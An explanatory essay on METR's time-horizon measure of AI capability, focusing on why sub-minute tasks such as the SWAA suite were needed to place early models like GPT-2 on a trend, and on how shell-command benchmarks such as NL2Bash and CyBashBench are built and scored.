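# Measuring AI capability with tasks that take people less than a minute

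## What a time horizon is and why it needs tasks of a few seconds

A time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length means how long a task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on roughly half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and a later version of the paper gives results for models from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to its o3, which METR added in April 2025.

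Recent models have time horizons of many hours. Early language models failed almost every task that takes a person longer than a minute, so measuring their horizons requires tasks of a few seconds, such as choosing the right file from a list of four or filling in one missing word of code.

The idea of grading AI by how long a task takes a person predates METR's paper. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) suggested treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a spectrum rather than a single threshold. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at quick trivia or at telling whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-minute AGI at looking up facts, answering questions about a short passage or blurring an image in Photoshop. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023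 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. Kwa and colleagues credit him with the idea, but they narrowed it to software and research tasks instead of most cognitive work, and they require success half the time instead of superiority to experts.

A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that the time a person takes on a task doesn't include the years they spent learning to do it. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in one second because he spent years building the intuition behind the answers, and no AI of the time could have answered them at all. METR tries to avoid this problem by writing tasks that need little context, so that a skilled outsider can start on them without knowing a particular project.

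### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR assigns each task a length, called its time rating. Where it can, METR times skilled people doing the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the geometric mean is 4 seconds (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8), a little below the ordinary average of 4.7. Human times tend to differ by factors more than by fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. For 21 of the longer tasks, they had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

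The ratings in the 2025 paper range from about a second to many hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files, one of which is named "run.sh". Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run far faster on a graphics card takes eight hours.

A model then attempts each task about eight times. Each attempt passes or fails, and the share of passes is the model's success rate on that task. METR assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

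p = sigmoid(slope × (log horizon − log task time))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The horizon and the slope are the two unknowns. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, because the two logarithms cancel at that length and sigmoid(0) is one half. The slope sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

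Equivalently, the odds of success equal (horizon ÷ task time) raised to the power of the slope, which is easier to calculate by hand. For example, a hypothetical model might have a horizon of 8 seconds and a slope of 0.7, in natural logarithms. On a two-second task, the ratio is 4, so the odds are 4^0.7, or about 2.64 to 1, and the success rate is about 73%. On a one-minute task, the ratio is 8/60, so the odds drop to about 0.24 to 1 and the success rate is about 20%.

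The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, writes the general formula as follows:

horizon at success rate p = horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/4, and 8 × (1/4)^(1/0.7) is about 1.1 seconds. So the invented model completes eight-second tasks half the time, but reaches 80% only on tasks of about a second. A slope of 0.7 is roughly realistic. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 when task length is measured in doublings, which is about 0.87 in natural logarithms.

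METR fits each model separately, choosing the horizon and slope that make the model's observed passes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

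A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's comparison across domains found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The measure makes sense only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This holds fairly well on METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success. It mostly does not hold for video question-answering, where the length of a video makes little difference to whether a model answers correctly. METR advises against computing a horizon there.

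### The difference from item response theory

The formula has a close relative in educational testing. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers use, predicts the chance that a person answers a question correctly from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In its common two-parameter form:

p = sigmoid(item slope × (ability − item difficulty))

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together from the answers, so a question that few test-takers get right counts as hard. METR instead sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its time rating. Only the model's ability is then left to estimate, and it is measured in seconds or hours rather than on an abstract scale.

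Kwa and colleagues give several reasons for preferring METR's method to item response theory. Under item response theory, a model's score may depend on how other models did, because their results help set the task difficulties. METR's horizon for a model depends only on that model's results. METR's method also fits one slope per model instead of one per task, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. With 170 tasks and 16 models, item response theory would need 170 difficulties, 170 slopes and 16 abilities, while METR's method needs 16 horizons and 16 slopes.

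Measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people also helps when comparing very weak and very strong models. GPT-2 passes some tasks that take a few seconds and none that take an hour, while a strong model of 2025 passes nearly all of the short tasks and some of the hour-long ones. These results alone give little indication of how much harder the long tasks are than the short ones, but human times provide a measure of the difference.

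Difficulty ratings based on human time are only as good as the match between human time and difficulty for a model, and METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" in its modelling post. Two tasks with the same rating can differ widely in how hard they are for models. Kwa and colleagues also gave up item response theory's tools for choosing the most informative questions. They left out the term for lucky guesses that some versions of the theory include, and this omission matters for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice tasks.

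### Why one-minute tasks are too long for early models

The case for sub-minute tasks, meaning tasks with a time rating under 60 seconds, runs as follows.

1. Only tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails fix its horizon.
2. Language models released before 2023 fail almost every task that takes a person more than a minute.
3. So a suite whose shortest tasks take a minute gives only an upper bound on the horizons of these models.
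4. That bound is too loose to place the models on a trend.
5. Placing them on a trend therefore takes shorter tasks.

The earlier example, worked backwards, shows why mixed results matter. If a model passes 73% of two-second tasks and 20% of one-minute tasks, there are two success rates and two unknowns, and only a horizon of 8 seconds with a slope of 0.7 fits both. If the model instead passes 0% of one-minute tasks and 0% of ten-minute tasks, a horizon of five seconds fits, given a steep enough slope, and so does a horizon of a tenth of a second. For any given slope, a shorter horizon always fits slightly better because it brings the predicted success rate closer to the observed zero, so nothing in the data stops the estimate from falling towards zero.

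A suite without short tasks has what test designers call a floor effect: weak models fail everything, so the score no longer separates the weak from the very weak. The opposite is a ceiling effect, where the test-taker passes everything. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observes that most benchmarks cover a relatively narrow range of difficulty, so they cannot follow models across many levels of capability. As models approach the maximum score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, their success on a question stops tracking the time it takes a person, and METR can no longer compute a robust horizon from the benchmark. METR's own suite has reached a similar point. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

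The claim that early models fail everything over a minute is based on HCAST, METR's suite of longer software tasks. Its shortest tasks take people about one minute, and most take more than four. The average success rate on HCAST was 0.00 for GPT-3 and 0.01 for GPT-3.5. Both scored zero on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. GPT-2 wasn't tested on either because it can't read enough text at once to use the software that lets a model issue commands. Kwa and colleagues entered zeros for it because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero. That inference seems safe, and removing the zeros made a negligible difference to their results.

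The cause of the zeros is less certain. HCAST tasks require a model to type commands in a fixed format, and GPT-3 got the format wrong even after a reminder, so some of its failures may reflect trouble using the tools rather than an inability to do the work. Whatever the cause, the longer tasks are still a poor way to measure early models, because scores of zero give so little information.

Suppose a model attempts 20 equally hard tasks of one minute each and fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so with 95% confidence the success rate is below 14%, or odds of about 0.16 to 1. The upper bound on the model's horizon is then 60 seconds × 0.16^(1/slope). This bound depends heavily on the slope, which can't be estimated from failures alone.

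| Slope (natural logs) | Horizon is below, after 20 failures in 20 | Horizon is below, after 100 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 0.7 | 4.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.5 | 18 seconds | 6 seconds |

With 20 failures, the bound varies almost thirtyfold across ordinary slopes. Adding more one-minute tasks widens this spread. After 100 failures, the bound is tighter for every slope but varies across slopes by a factor of about 600.

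One could borrow a slope from stronger models, and METR's modelling post gives some support for this. Among the curves it compared, on models from GPT-4 onwards, a single slope shared by all models best predicted results on unseen tasks. Borrowing the average slope of 0.87 would put the bound at about 7 seconds after 20 failures. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both come out as "below 7 seconds", and nobody could tell from that bound whether GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, or by how much.

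Tasks that take people a few seconds solve this problem. The hypothetical model with the eight-second horizon would pass about 81% of one-second tasks and 28% of thirty-second tasks. It would pass some tasks and fail others at every length in between, and these results would be enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope.

Sub-minute tasks would also matter for measuring strong models' horizons at very high reliability. By the formula, a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87 has a 99% horizon of a little over half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need very short tasks, and many more of them. One of the paper's main authors says in a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) that each band of task lengths would need around 300 highly diverse tasks, with well under 1% of them faulty.

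### METR's exploratory trend and the decision to build SWAA

In exploratory work for the 2025 paper, before METR added short tasks, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models released in 2023 and 2024 using only HCAST and RE-Bench. The horizon appeared to double about every six months, but the error bars were very wide, and only two of the models came from 2023, both versions of GPT-4. When the researchers fitted the trend to the 2024 models alone, the doubling time fell to about three months.

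Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the time horizon doubles every six months or every three. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, roughly eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. Eight doublings take four years at the slower rate and two at the faster. An error in a single horizon matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the forecast date would slip by one doubling time, which is three or six months.

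Kwa and colleagues extended the series back to older models, because more models from 2024 would not have settled which rate was the better guide to the longer run. They built Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a suite of 66 software tasks. Each task is a single decision or short entry that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Adding SWAA reduced the length of the shortest task in the combined collection from one minute to under two seconds. It also let them include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all of which scored above zero on the new tasks.

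### Could the trend start in 2023?

A sceptic could argue that METR doesn't need to measure GPT-2. If early models are so hard to place, the trend could start with GPT-4, the first model in the series to make real progress on longer tasks. The blog post that accompanied the 2025 paper lends this view some support, since it says that recent trends may predict the future better than those from before 2024.

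The practical reason for using tasks of a few seconds in early 2025 was that two models from 2023 were too few to establish a trend. The longer series these tasks allow also depends less on each point. According to METR's note on limitations, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope of the trend barely changes. That sixfold difference is about 2.6 doublings. The exploratory data spanned only five doublings, so an error of that size in the earliest model's horizon would have been about half of the total rise. The rise from GPT-2's measured two seconds to o3's 110 minutes is nearly twelve doublings.

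The objection is stronger now than it was then, because METR has since measured many more models. METR (2026), which introduced an enlarged suite named Time Horizon 1.1, reports separate growth rates for models since 2023 and since 2024. Someone who cares only about the next year or two could reasonably use those rates, but they are sensitive to the choice of tasks. The change of suite alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The rate over the whole period did not change, but METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models, so the early part of the curve still depends on the SWAA measurements of 2025.

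A trend that starts in 2023 also cannot show whether growth is faster now than it was before then. Checking this requires time horizons for earlier models, even rough ones.

### Would an existing easy benchmark have done?

Researchers already had simple tests that early language models could partly pass. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Using one of these would have saved METR from writing new tasks.

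Kwa and colleagues answer that such benchmarks test skills that do not apply directly to software engineering, while SWAA tasks are actions that developers take in their work and that also occur inside the longer tasks. This argument has some merit because horizons vary so much between domains. Suppose that METR had measured GPT-2 on word prediction and o3 on software, and that the same model's horizon was fifty times longer in one domain than in the other. A factor of fifty is between five and six doublings, almost half of the doublings measured from GPT-2 to o3. The trend would then have combined progress over time with the effect of switching domains, with no way to separate them. It is unknown whether the real gap between word prediction and software is close to that large.

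The reply on quality is weaker. The note on limitations concedes that SWAA is "lower quality" than GSM8K and some other easy benchmarks. It defends using SWAA on the grounds that the error bars are "super wide" without it, and that a rough estimate for GPT-2 is good enough for the trend as long as the tasks are not badly biased. SWAA also differs less from GSM8K than the paper suggests, since one of SWAA's five task families is simple arithmetic, some of it with no software setting.

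## What counts as a single-step task: METR's 66 software actions

A single-step task is one that a person finishes with one decision or one short entry. The question includes all the details needed, so the person doesn't have to look up, open or try anything first. The task may still require professional knowledge, such as what a shell script is. Kwa and colleagues rule out only what they call context, which is information that an experienced employee uses but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack.

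How long a task takes can depend on how much context a person already has. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. An engineer who maintained the repository took about five minutes to add simple comments to ten Python files, while a contractor took 93 minutes. A single-step task should take both of them about the same time, because the question contains all the context they need.

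A single-step task also differs from the first few seconds of a longer one. METR reviewed recordings of 50 timed attempts at its longer tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If someone were stopped after ten seconds, they would usually still be reading and have no answer to score.

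The line between a single-step task and a trivia question is harder to draw. "In what year did Python first appear?" takes one short entry and no exploration. It would not belong in SWAA, because METR means each SWAA question to match an action in software work, and developers rarely need that date to get anything done. The difference is small and lies in the question's content, not its form. Kwa and colleagues themselves describe their tasks under a minute as measuring "knowledge relevant to professional software engineering". Looking up a fact on Wikipedia, one of the shortest HCAST tasks, is not a single step, because the person has to search.

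In an interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, suggested that the time horizon roughly tracks the number of actions a task requires, though he called the idea "mushy". By that measure, every SWAA task is the same length, one action. Yet the tasks are rated at anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds, so the differences in time must come from something else, probably how much there is to read or how hard the arithmetic is.

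### The five families

SWAA has three families of multiple-choice decisions and two in which the person types an answer. METR has published questions only from the file-selection family, so the other examples here are invented.

| Family | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File selection | Picks the file that has some property or is worth reading in a given situation | Which file is a shell script? (METR's own) |
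| Alert triage | Decides which team at a company should investigate an alert | The database has run out of disk space: infrastructure, design, sales or legal? |
| Request routing | Chooses the action that a request calls for | A user has forgotten a password: send a reset link, issue a refund, close the account or restart the server? |
| Code completion | Types one missing word of code | The gap in "for i ___ range(10):" |
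| Arithmetic | Solves a simple sum, either bare or as a software-themed word problem | A script copies 40 files a minute. How many does it copy in five minutes? |

The options for the shell-script question are "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". The other published question is which file most likely contains a password, and its options are "credentials.txt", "installation_notes.txt", "main.py" and "launcher_win.exe". Rein described the password question as representative of the tasks METR wrote at this length.

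### How METR wrote and filtered the tasks

METR's staff wrote 71 tasks without running any model on them. This guards against choosing tasks because current models fail them. Kwa and colleagues name two well-known benchmarks whose questions were filtered in that way, against the best models of the day: HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

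Such filtering would have made SWAA unsuitable for comparing models. GPT-3 passed 65% of the finished suite. If METR had kept only the tasks GPT-3 failed, its score would have been about zero, and its horizon would again have been impossible to estimate. An equally able model that failed different tasks would have scored well, and the gap between the two would have come entirely from the filter. Choosing tasks because GPT-2 could pass them would have had the opposite effect, inflating GPT-2's score relative to other models' scores.

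Writing the tasks blind reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the authors knew roughly what models could do. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR says it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, and acknowledges possible selection bias. This describes the longer tasks better than SWAA, since the strong models of the time passed almost all of SWAA. For SWAA, METR needed tasks short enough for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to pass some of them, and aimed for 2 to 15 seconds. The authors could have favoured questions that suit a weak model without running one.

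METR then had its own employees attempt the tasks, with four people on each multiple-choice question and three on each question with a typed answer. It dropped the five tasks that more than one person failed, which left 66. One failure may be a slip, but two among three or four skilled people suggest that the question is unclear or the official answer is wrong. Because METR removed tasks based on human failures, this step did not select directly on what models can do. But unclear questions are probably hard for models too, so removing them may have raised every model's score a little. METR also settled the wording of its prompts on a separate set of practice tasks, so that it could not tune the prompts to the real ones.

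Almost all of the suite remains private. METR counted one of the 66 tasks as public in its modelling post of March 2026, although the 2025 paper prints two questions. Secrecy keeps the answers out of the data on which companies train new models. It does little for measurements of the earliest models, which were trained before the questions were written, and strong models pass nearly everything in SWAA anyway. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tasks resemble software work, because they have only two questions and five short descriptions to go on.

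### Software work or knowledge of file names?

The four files in the shell-script question are all called "run" and differ only in their endings, so the question tests whether someone knows that shell scripts usually end in ".sh". Developers often use this fact, for example to pick out "run.sh" as the file that starts a program they have just downloaded. A person or model that didn't know the convention would take longer to find the right file.

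The SWAA question covers only part of what the developer does. The developer first has to realise that a script for starting the program probably exists and that finding it would help. The question skips this step and gives four options, so it tests only knowledge of file names, which is a necessary but small part of the work.

The password question takes a little more judgement, because installation notes sometimes contain passwords and careless programmers leave them in code, so the task is to pick the most likely file. But the link in meaning between "password" and "credentials" is enough to find the answer, and a model may only need to have learned which words occur together in text. Rein says that GPT-2 gets this question right, and he would bet that BERT, an older and weaker model that METR did not test, would too. An actual developer or intruder could open all the likely files, which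 would take a few more seconds but wouldn't depend on a guess.

### From single steps to long tasks

If long tasks consist of steps like these, success on single steps might predict success on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues report average success rates on both suites.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% |
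| Claude 3 Opus | 98% | 25% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 scored 95% on SWAA. METR's employees had the same success rate, with 236 successes in 249 timed attempts, even though they could retry the typed answers. So GPT-3.5 was about as reliable as skilled people on single steps, but it failed almost everything longer. Some of its failures may come from trouble with the command format, as with GPT-3, but GPT-4 shows a similar gap. GPT-4 scored only three points higher than GPT-3.5 on SWAA, but 22 points higher on HCAST.

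A simple model of chaining explains part of this. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability q, and any mistake fails the whole task. The model then succeeds with probability q^n. If each step takes a person five seconds, a one-minute task has 12 steps and a four-minute task has 48. With q at 95%, the model would finish about 54% of the one-minute tasks and 9% of the four-minute ones. A small error rate on each step can therefore make failure nearly certain on long tasks.

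SWAA cannot rank strong models, because 66 tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a model that gets 99.5% of steps right from one that gets 99.99% right. By the same arithmetic, the first model would complete an hour-long task of 720 five-second steps about 3% of the time, and the second about 93%. The assumptions behind this arithmetic are also unrealistic, since few HCAST tasks fail because of a single mistake, and a model that notices an error can often fix it.

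Noticing and fixing errors matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs of a later version of GPT-4 by cause. In 12 of them, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up or submitted an answer too early. Neither can happen in a task that ends after one answer. Another 6 failures came from wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic, which a single-step task can detect, and 4 came from poor planning or choice of tools, which it can detect only in part. o1 abandoned the task early in half of the 32 failures examined. Failing at single steps is a strong sign that a model will fail at longer work, but passing them leaves most causes of failure untested.

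### The dispute over whether the tasks represent work

METR justifies SWAA by arguing that these short actions recur in developers' work and inside METR's longer tasks. This is plausible, but METR infers it from the nature of the work. Counting how often such decisions occur in recordings of developers would provide stronger evidence.

Several critics think METR's tasks are too far from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived. He notes that METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as limited resources or changing surroundings, but only rated tasks that take a minute or more. This left out SWAA, whose tidy questions would presumably have scored close to zero. Among the tasks it rated, METR found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Witkin's main complaint is that METR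 timed people who were unfamiliar with the work and therefore slow. This applies less to SWAA because, as he grants, the times for very short tasks are probably more stable.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay from 2025, argues that METR's tasks are mostly very simple and that none requires a new idea. It compares forecasting transformative AI from such tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records. It also argues that tasks with automatically checkable answers favour AI, because companies can train models on them. The criticism that the tasks are simple is fair in the case of SWAA. The point about training matters less for the models that SWAA was meant to measure, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting text rather than by practising on tasks with checked answers.

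A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* describes the collection as three different benchmarks presented as a single benchmark, and calls SWAA a very basic one that models had saturated by about GPT-4. The success rates support this. The shortest tasks in METR's trend test whether a model recognises the right answer, while the longer ones test whether it can carry out a project.

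SWAA tasks leave out noticing what needs to be done, so the critics are right that a high score doesn't show that a model can take over the seconds-long parts of a developer's job. Researchers can still use SWAA to place GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a trend, as long as a three-second SWAA task is about as hard for a model as other three-second steps in software work.

Even that is uncertain. A list of four options saves people time, but it probably helps a model like GPT-2 more, since GPT-2 cannot search through a folder at all. SWAA would then make the early horizons look too long and the growth since then look slower than it was. With only two questions published, nobody outside METR can estimate the size of the effect.

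### Short tasks that models find hard

The time ratings are based on the idea that tasks are easier for models when they take people less time. Filan asked Rein about a worry that Ngo's reader had also raised, that some tasks are quick only for people with the right training. Rein replied that METR wants to separate length from expertise. Models already answer science questions that few people can, but they still struggle with ordinary chores.

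In 2025, visual puzzles were a clear example of tasks that were quick for people but hard for AI models. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* describes its author's attempt at ten puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. He figured out most of them in under a minute each, though entering the answers took longer. No model at the time could solve more than a few per cent of these puzzles, but models quickly improved and are now good at them.

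Other gaps have lasted longer. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that much shorter horizons are easy to find outside software. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. METR still cited horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which would give the model a horizon of about 3 to 7 minutes there. With the average slope of 0.87, it would fail between 9% and 18% of screen tasks that take a person 30 seconds, but only about 0.4% of equally long software tasks. These are rough estimates rather than test scores, because the ratio comes from other models. They suggest that a rating of a few seconds marks a task as easy only within the domain where METR measured it.

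METR's modelling post reports that models occasionally fail tasks in its own suite that should be very easy. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, failed some that take people less than 15 minutes. People also fail trivial tasks, and the post mentions research that puts their failure rate at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100.

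## Shell-command tasks: writing them and deciding whether an answer is right

A shell is a program that runs the commands a person types into a terminal window. Bash is the usual shell on Linux computers. A Bash command normally names a program, sets options with flags and supplies arguments. For example, `grep -c draft notes.txt` prints the number of lines in notes.txt that contain "draft". The program `grep` searches text, the flag `-c` tells it to count matching lines, and the arguments are the word to look for and the file to search. A vertical bar passes the output of one command to the next, and the resulting chain is called a pipeline.

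Shell commands suit tests that take less than a minute because someone who knows the program can type one in a few seconds, and system administrators and security staff do so all day. A command is also a finished piece of work, whereas most SWAA questions ask for a choice from a list. A computer can also run the command and record its output and which files it changed.

Shell commands are harder to score than SWAA's typed answers, which are a single word or number and can usually be checked against one stored answer. Most jobs in a shell have several correct commands, and a scorer has to accept all of them.

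### NL2Bash, a collection from 2018

The best-known source of short shell tasks is *NL2Bash*, a set of English sentences paired with commands. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) collected it to train a translation system that would let people control a computer in plain English. They hired ten freelancers who knew shell scripting to search question-and-answer forums, tutorials, technical blogs and course materials for one-line commands. The freelancers copied each command and either copied or wrote a one-sentence description of it. Each collected about 50 pairs an hour, and together they collected 12,609.

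A cleaning program then removed commands that broke the rules in the Linux manuals or contained code in another programming language, such as Python. It also removed commands that make sense only in context, such as variable assignments and loops. This left 9,305 pairs, with a median command length of seven tokens (a token is roughly one program name, flag or argument). Each remaining command stands alone, which happens to bring the collection close to METR's idea of a single-step task.

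Lin and colleagues began NL2Bash by gathering commands that use `find`, which searches for files, and `find` appears 6,268 times in the finished set. The next most common program, `xargs`, appears 1,047 times, and the 52 least common programs appear 984 times combined, so a random sample from NL2Bash would largely measure how well a model knows `find`. The best translation system that Lin and colleagues tried got 36% of the commands fully right at its first attempt.

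### CyBashBench and its six formats

Sean Peters, a software engineer, wrote CyBashBench in 2025 for a study that applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity, the work of breaking into computer systems. His longer tasks came from hacking competitions, and he needed much shorter ones to measure models such as GPT-2. Peters rated CyBashBench's 200 terminal tasks as taking a person 1 to 30 seconds each, mostly by estimate.

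He included only tasks that a security professional would plausibly do often, and he applied this rule more strictly to shorter tasks. Research on speed tests suggests that people do very short tasks quickly when practice has made them automatic. An expert can type the command that lists a folder's contents in about a second, but might need a minute and the manual to write an equally short command for a rare job. The rule makes ratings of a few seconds believable, but it also selects the commands that appear most often in tutorials and forums, and so in language models' training text.

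Peters wrote the tasks in six formats, borrowing ideas from NL2Bash and SWAA. The invented examples below all involve counting the lines in notes.txt that contain "draft".

1. Full translation: the person sees only the description and types the whole command, such as `grep draft notes.txt | wc -l`. The second half, `wc -l`, counts the lines it receives.
2. Prefix completion: the description comes with the opening `grep draft`, and the person finishes the line.
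3. Last step of a pipeline: the person sees `grep draft notes.txt |` and adds the final command, `wc -l`.
4. Fill-in-the-blank: the person supplies a missing flag or argument, as in `grep draft notes.txt | wc ___`.
5. One missing token: the person supplies exactly one token, as in `grep draft notes.txt | ___ -l`.
6. Multiple choice: the person picks the flag that makes `wc` count lines from `-c`, `-l`, `-w` and `-m`.

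For the full translation, the person has to recall two programs, a flag and how to join them. The fourth and fifth formats require one item each. In the multiple-choice version, the person only has to recognise `-l`, and a model that knows nothing about `wc` still has a one-in-four chance of guessing right.

The same knowledge can therefore be tested in a two-second task or a ten-second one. If the tasks rated longest are mostly full translations and those rated shortest are mostly multiple choice, some of the drop in success on longer tasks would come from the change in format. Comparing success across formats for tasks with the same time rating would show how much.

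Peters added 162 full-translation items from NL2Bash and rated them at 4 seconds to 4 minutes. They include wording by other people, general file handling as well as security work, and more elaborate commands than his own CyBashBench items. Both sets have items rated between 4 and 30 seconds, so they can be checked against each other. A model should do about equally well on NL2Bash items and CyBashBench full translations with the same rating. A large gap would mean that the ratings, the wording or the scoring differed between the sets.

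### Two commands with the same effect

Even a blank for a single flag can have more than one right answer, since `wc --lines` does the same as `wc -l`, and the number grows quickly for full translations. NL2Bash stores an average of 1.09 commands per description, and never more than nine, so it misses many correct ones. A fair scorer has to recognise when two different commands have the same effect, which is called functional equivalence.

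Suppose notes.txt has four lines, two of which contain "draft". The stored answer is `grep draft notes.txt | wc -l`, and a model answers `grep -c draft notes.txt`. Both commands print 2, and their outputs would match on any other ordinary text file. A scorer that requires an exact match with the stored answer marks the model wrong.

A scorer that runs both commands gets this case right. But running them shows only that they agree on the files in the test folder. The following two commands are both meant to delete every file whose name ends in ".tmp":

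- `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete`
- `find . -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm`

The `-delete` version removes the files itself, while the `xargs` version passes a list of names to `rm`, the program that deletes files. In a folder that contains a.tmp and b.tmp, either command removes both, and comparing the folders afterwards shows no difference. If the folder also contains files named "budget" and "budget old.tmp", `xargs` splits the second name at the space and passes "budget" and "old.tmp" to `rm`. `rm` then deletes "budget", reports that "old.tmp" does not exist, and leaves "budget old.tmp" in place.

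Better test files would catch this error, but Lin and colleagues point out that Bash is a full programming language, so no procedure can decide for every pair of commands whether they are equivalent.

Reference answers can fail in the same way. Lin and colleagues give three commands for collecting every JPG image on a computer into one archive. One of them recreates the archive for each image it finds, so the finished archive contains only the last image. A test on a machine with a single image would miss this error, because all three commands would produce the same archive.

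Lin and colleagues left checking answers by running the commands to future work. Instead, three freelancers judged each translation, and the majority decided. Agreement between pairs of judges on full commands ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement is good, but human judging is too slow for a study that tests many models on hundreds of tasks.

### How often automatic scorers are right

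InterCode-Bash, a benchmark from 2023, uses 224 pairs from NL2Bash. For each pair, it runs the model's command and the stored command in two identical containers, which are isolated copies of a small Linux system. It then compares which files changed, what the files contain and what the commands printed. An answer passes only if all three match.

The comparison of printed output relies on shared words, so it can reject a correct answer whose output looks different. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the disk usage of the current folder. Either `du -s .` or `du -d 0 -h` would satisfy the person who asked, but the first prints a bare number and the second prints the same size in units such as megabytes.

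To measure how often scoring methods are right, Westenfelder and colleagues prepared 300 equivalent pairs, each made of two correct commands for the same description. They made 300 non-equivalent pairs by matching each command with an answer from ten rows away in the list. A method that rejected every pair would be right 50% of the time. Exact match would do no better, because the two commands in each equivalent pair have different text.

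| Scoring method | Correct answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording between the commands (BLEU, a measure from machine translation) | 39% | 69% |
| GPT-4 reads both commands | 51% | 76% |
| Run both, compare the words in the output (InterCode-Bash's method) | 65% | 82% |
| Run both, compare the meaning of the output with an embedding model | 83% | 90% |
| Run both, GPT-4 reads the output | 91% | 95% |

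An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. None of the methods in the table accepted more than about 3% of the wrong answers. Almost all their errors were rejections of correct answers. GPT-4 alone missed half of the equivalent pairs, probably because it could not reliably work out what a command would do. Changing one flag can completely alter a command's result, and two commands with no words in common can produce the same result. Giving GPT-4 the output from running the commands raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points.

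These figures overstate how well all the methods work, because the wrong answers were answers to other questions, while a model that fails usually writes something close to the right command. Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens (2026), in *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, wrote realistic mistakes for the same tasks, such as deleting every file in a folder instead of only the text files, or counting the words in the wrong file.

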